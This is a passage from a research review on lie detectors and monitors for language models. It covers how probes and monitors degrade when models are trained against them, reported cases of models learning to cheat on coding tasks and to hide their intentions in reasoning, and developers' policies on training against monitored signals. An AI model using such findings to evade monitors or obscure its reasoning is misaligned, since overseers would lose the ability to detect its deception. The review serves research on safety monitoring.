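Part of the decline came from badly placed thresholds. The AUC of the probe that reads answers fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers. Training seems responsible for the decline in the "did you lie?" probe, which scored 0.85 when the researchers produced one of the same hidden behaviors with instructions instead.

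A language model that read the subject's reasoning did best on trained lies, scoring 0.82. However, the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favored this detector.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, four detectors were all better at catching instructed lies in more capable models. It isn't clear whether this also holds for trained lies, and none of the models had trained against a detector. Developers who test a monitor only on instructed lies may therefore greatly overestimate it. A faulty threshold can add to this overestimate. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold in an earlier study's code, the share of lies caught at a false positive rate of 1% fell from at least 96% to 73%.

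The contest results were better but uneven. The leading team reached an AUC of about 0.97 on the public leaderboard, and EleutherAI's entry reached 0.945. But the organizers' basic language-model judge averaged 0.96 on one of the two datasets and 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI later tested five linear probes on a wider collection, and each gave honest answers higher suspicion scores than lies on at least one dataset.

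### Shared weights and shared origins

A monitor with a similar background to the model can estimate what the model knows. EleutherAI tested this by pairing the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The reply gives no clue about whether it is a lie, but three other models detected the lies with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the small model Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question predicted the lies even better, with an AUC of about 0.82. The three models had apparently used their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's.

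Monitoring works less well when the model has information that the monitor lacks, as a stronger model often will. Monitors with similar training may also miss the same lies. If two monitors each miss 10% of lies, only 1% escape both when their misses are independent, but 10% still escape when they miss exactly the same ones.

If the monitor and the model share weights, training a separate adapter for each, as La Malfa and colleagues do, would stop their updates from interfering with each other. But both would still start with the same knowledge and the same gaps.

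A held-out monitor should also be independent enough that training against another monitor doesn't ruin it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used one frozen monitor to help determine the reward and three others to evaluate the finished model. The researchers chose which saved version to test by its reward on validation examples rather than by the three held-out monitors' scores, which would have been a mild form of training on the test.

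A monitor can get worse even if it has no influence on training. *Held Out Monitors Sometimes Degrade Even When Not Trained*, from Aether Research, reports on a few dozen runs in which Qwen3-8B could earn full marks on coding tasks by cheating. In most runs, the researchers penalized the model for looking suspicious to one monitor, then checked several others. Training against a probe made every language-model monitor worse at separating cheating from honest code, and training against a weak language-model monitor made the probes worse. The strongest monitors were very hard to evade, and training against them seemed to improve most of the others.

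These results come from one model in one environment, with wide error margins. But they suggest that developers can't assume a probe will keep working after a model is trained against a language-model monitor just because the two monitors work differently.

Changing the threshold can repair a monitor if its suspicion scores have dropped for both cheating and honest code, but not if the two sets of scores now overlap. In one run, a strong monitor's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810 because honest code had also come to look suspicious.

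Ordinary training can also make deception probes less accurate. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review by another Aether researcher, cites a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in which models trained without a probe penalty learned to cheat. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples from the same task reached 1.00, so the models still contained the information needed to detect the cheating.

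### Keeping old deceivers

Kirchner and colleagues trained each verifier on solutions from every earlier round. This is a sensible default, but old lies leave less room in the training set for new ones. If a monitor trains on 1,000 lies per round, half of them from the latest deceiver, and ten earlier rounds share the other half, each earlier round supplies only 50. Developers could fill more of that half with old lies that the current monitor has started to miss.

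As the collection grows, developers also need to watch for a rising false positive rate, which is similar to the drawback of generality in bacteria. If they revise what an honest answer must contain, much as prinias have changed their eggs, they need to replace old honest examples too.

Saved text is only a partial record for a probe because it doesn't include the model's activations. Developers can get activations by having the current model reread an old lie, but a model reading a lie may not represent it the way the model that told it did. Saved copies of old deceivers are more useful because they can also produce new lies on new tasks.

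Developers can't test a monitor on the lies they used to train it, which is a serious constraint when they have only a few confirmed cases. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found that when positive examples were scarce, probes for spam and dishonesty worked better on average if trained with many negative examples rather than equal numbers of each. A developer with few lies can therefore get more out of them by adding many honest examples, which may leave some lies free for testing.

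### Which side should update more often

The best pace depends on whether the deceiver is only a training partner or the model that developers intend to release.

If the deceiver is only a training partner for the monitor, developers can train it for a long time between updates to the monitor. The monitor then learns from the lies that work best against its current version. Anil and colleagues used the same order, with the verifier committing first and the prover responding. The deceiver must still succeed sometimes, or the two sides will disengage and stop learning from each other.

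If developers intend to release the model, long training against a fixed monitor is more dangerous, because every lie the monitor misses earns reward. In the harmfulness experiments described earlier, refitting the probe after each step worked much better than keeping it frozen.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones. He argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that a new probe can probably still read a model trained against a frozen probe, whereas repeatedly retraining the probe penalizes the model for being readable by any probe of that kind. A commenter replied that if new probes have easily followed the model's changes so far, the model will probably keep changing in ways they can follow.

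The evidence so far doesn't confirm Nanda's fear. In the experiment that refitted probes at every step to make Qwen3-14B more honest, new linear probes worked about as well after training as before. Wehner and Fritz didn't retrain their probes during optimization, but they also found that retraining them afterward restored high accuracy. Longer runs might still have the effect Nanda describes.

In practice, the supply of labels may limit how often it is useful to update the monitor. Updates that come faster than people can find and confirm new lies will at best correct for drift.

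### What developers say about training on monitored signals

OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind and publishes tests of how much its models' reasoning reveals.

Keeping to such a policy has proved difficult. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had accidentally rewarded or penalized the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident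 would otherwise have caused.

Reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. The decrease alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

Anthropic treats its audits and its monitoring during training and after release as a "test set" and doesn't train against them directly. When one of them reveals a problem, the company builds a simple, separate test for developing a fix and takes the training data from a third source. It acknowledges that what the monitors find still influences training indirectly.

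Anthropic also had a technical error that gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticized the company for repeated failures of this kind, but noted that Anthropic's safety claims didn't depend much on readable reasoning. For the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic put the share at 2.7% or more, according to the investment platform Webull, and aims to bring it below 0.1%.

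Others defend training on monitored signals under certain conditions. Nanda points out that all training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behavior, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internal activations. He also doubts that current lie detectors are good enough to be worth reserving for testing. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with some techniques for reading a model's internals and testing with others. Goodfire, a company that develops such techniques, has a commercial interest in their use.

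The Aether review accepts training on activations if developers hold back measures that are independent of the ones they train against. It prefers probes to monitors of reasoning because developers can train new probes on other data or other layers of the model. A monitor that reads the written reasoning can't recover a plan that no longer appears there. The review also argues for strong KL and detector penalties. *The Deception Problem*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports honest models under similar conditions. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025), who works at FAR.AI, still calls the method risky without good validation.

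A critic who replied to Nanda's post doubts that developers will wait for such validation. The critic expects companies to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehavior, and thinks companies should first have to show that it doesn't. The critic also stresses that if training against a model's internals seems to remove bad behavior, the developer may have no deeper evidence to check whether it really did.

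Under most of these positions, developers should keep some measure out of training. The positions differ on which measures developers can give up by training on them, and too few experiments have tested whether the remaining ones stay reliable. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that nearly all of the about 25 researchers at a February 2026 meeting agreed that every serious study of deception detection should establish ground truth. They considered robustness to training against the detector important but too demanding to require of every study. Many new detectors will therefore lack the evidence that developers need before using them in co-training.

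### A check with 50 known lies

Developers can check a monitor for damage by keeping 50 known lies out of training and running the monitor on them after each round. If its catch rate on such lies falls from 90% to 70%, it should flag about 35 of them instead of about 45.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. If each lie has a 90% chance of being caught, the monitor should flag about 45 of 50, and the probability that it flags 35 or fewer is about 1 in 14,000. The evidence is weaker if developers know the earlier rate only from a separate sample of 50 lies, but a gap this large would still arise by chance in only about one in 80 comparisons.

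Small declines in a monitor's detection rate are hard to notice. Suppose developers test the monitor on 50 deceptive answers and investigate whenever it flags 40 or fewer. They will investigate about 2% of the time if it still catches 90% of deceptive answers, and 96% of the time if its rate has fallen to 70%. But they will investigate only 56% of the time if the rate is 80%, and 21% if it is 85%. Developers also have to run the monitor on honest answers each time, because a lower threshold for flagging could keep the count at 45 while increasing false alarms.

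The check can show that a monitor has forgotten old lies or that a probe no longer fits the model, but not that the model has started to lie differently. A frozen monitor that reads only text will classify the 50 kept lies the same way however much the model changes. If 80% of the model's lies are now of a new kind, of which the monitor catches 30%, and it still catches 90% of the old kind, it will flag about 45 of the 50 kept lies but only 42% of the lies the model now tells.

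Developers therefore need to replace the lies they have kept with recent ones. They can find these by having experts check a random sample of the model's outputs. If 1% of outputs are lies, finding 50 takes about 5,000 checks. Searching only the outputs that the monitor has flagged would take far less work but would find only lies that the monitor already catches.
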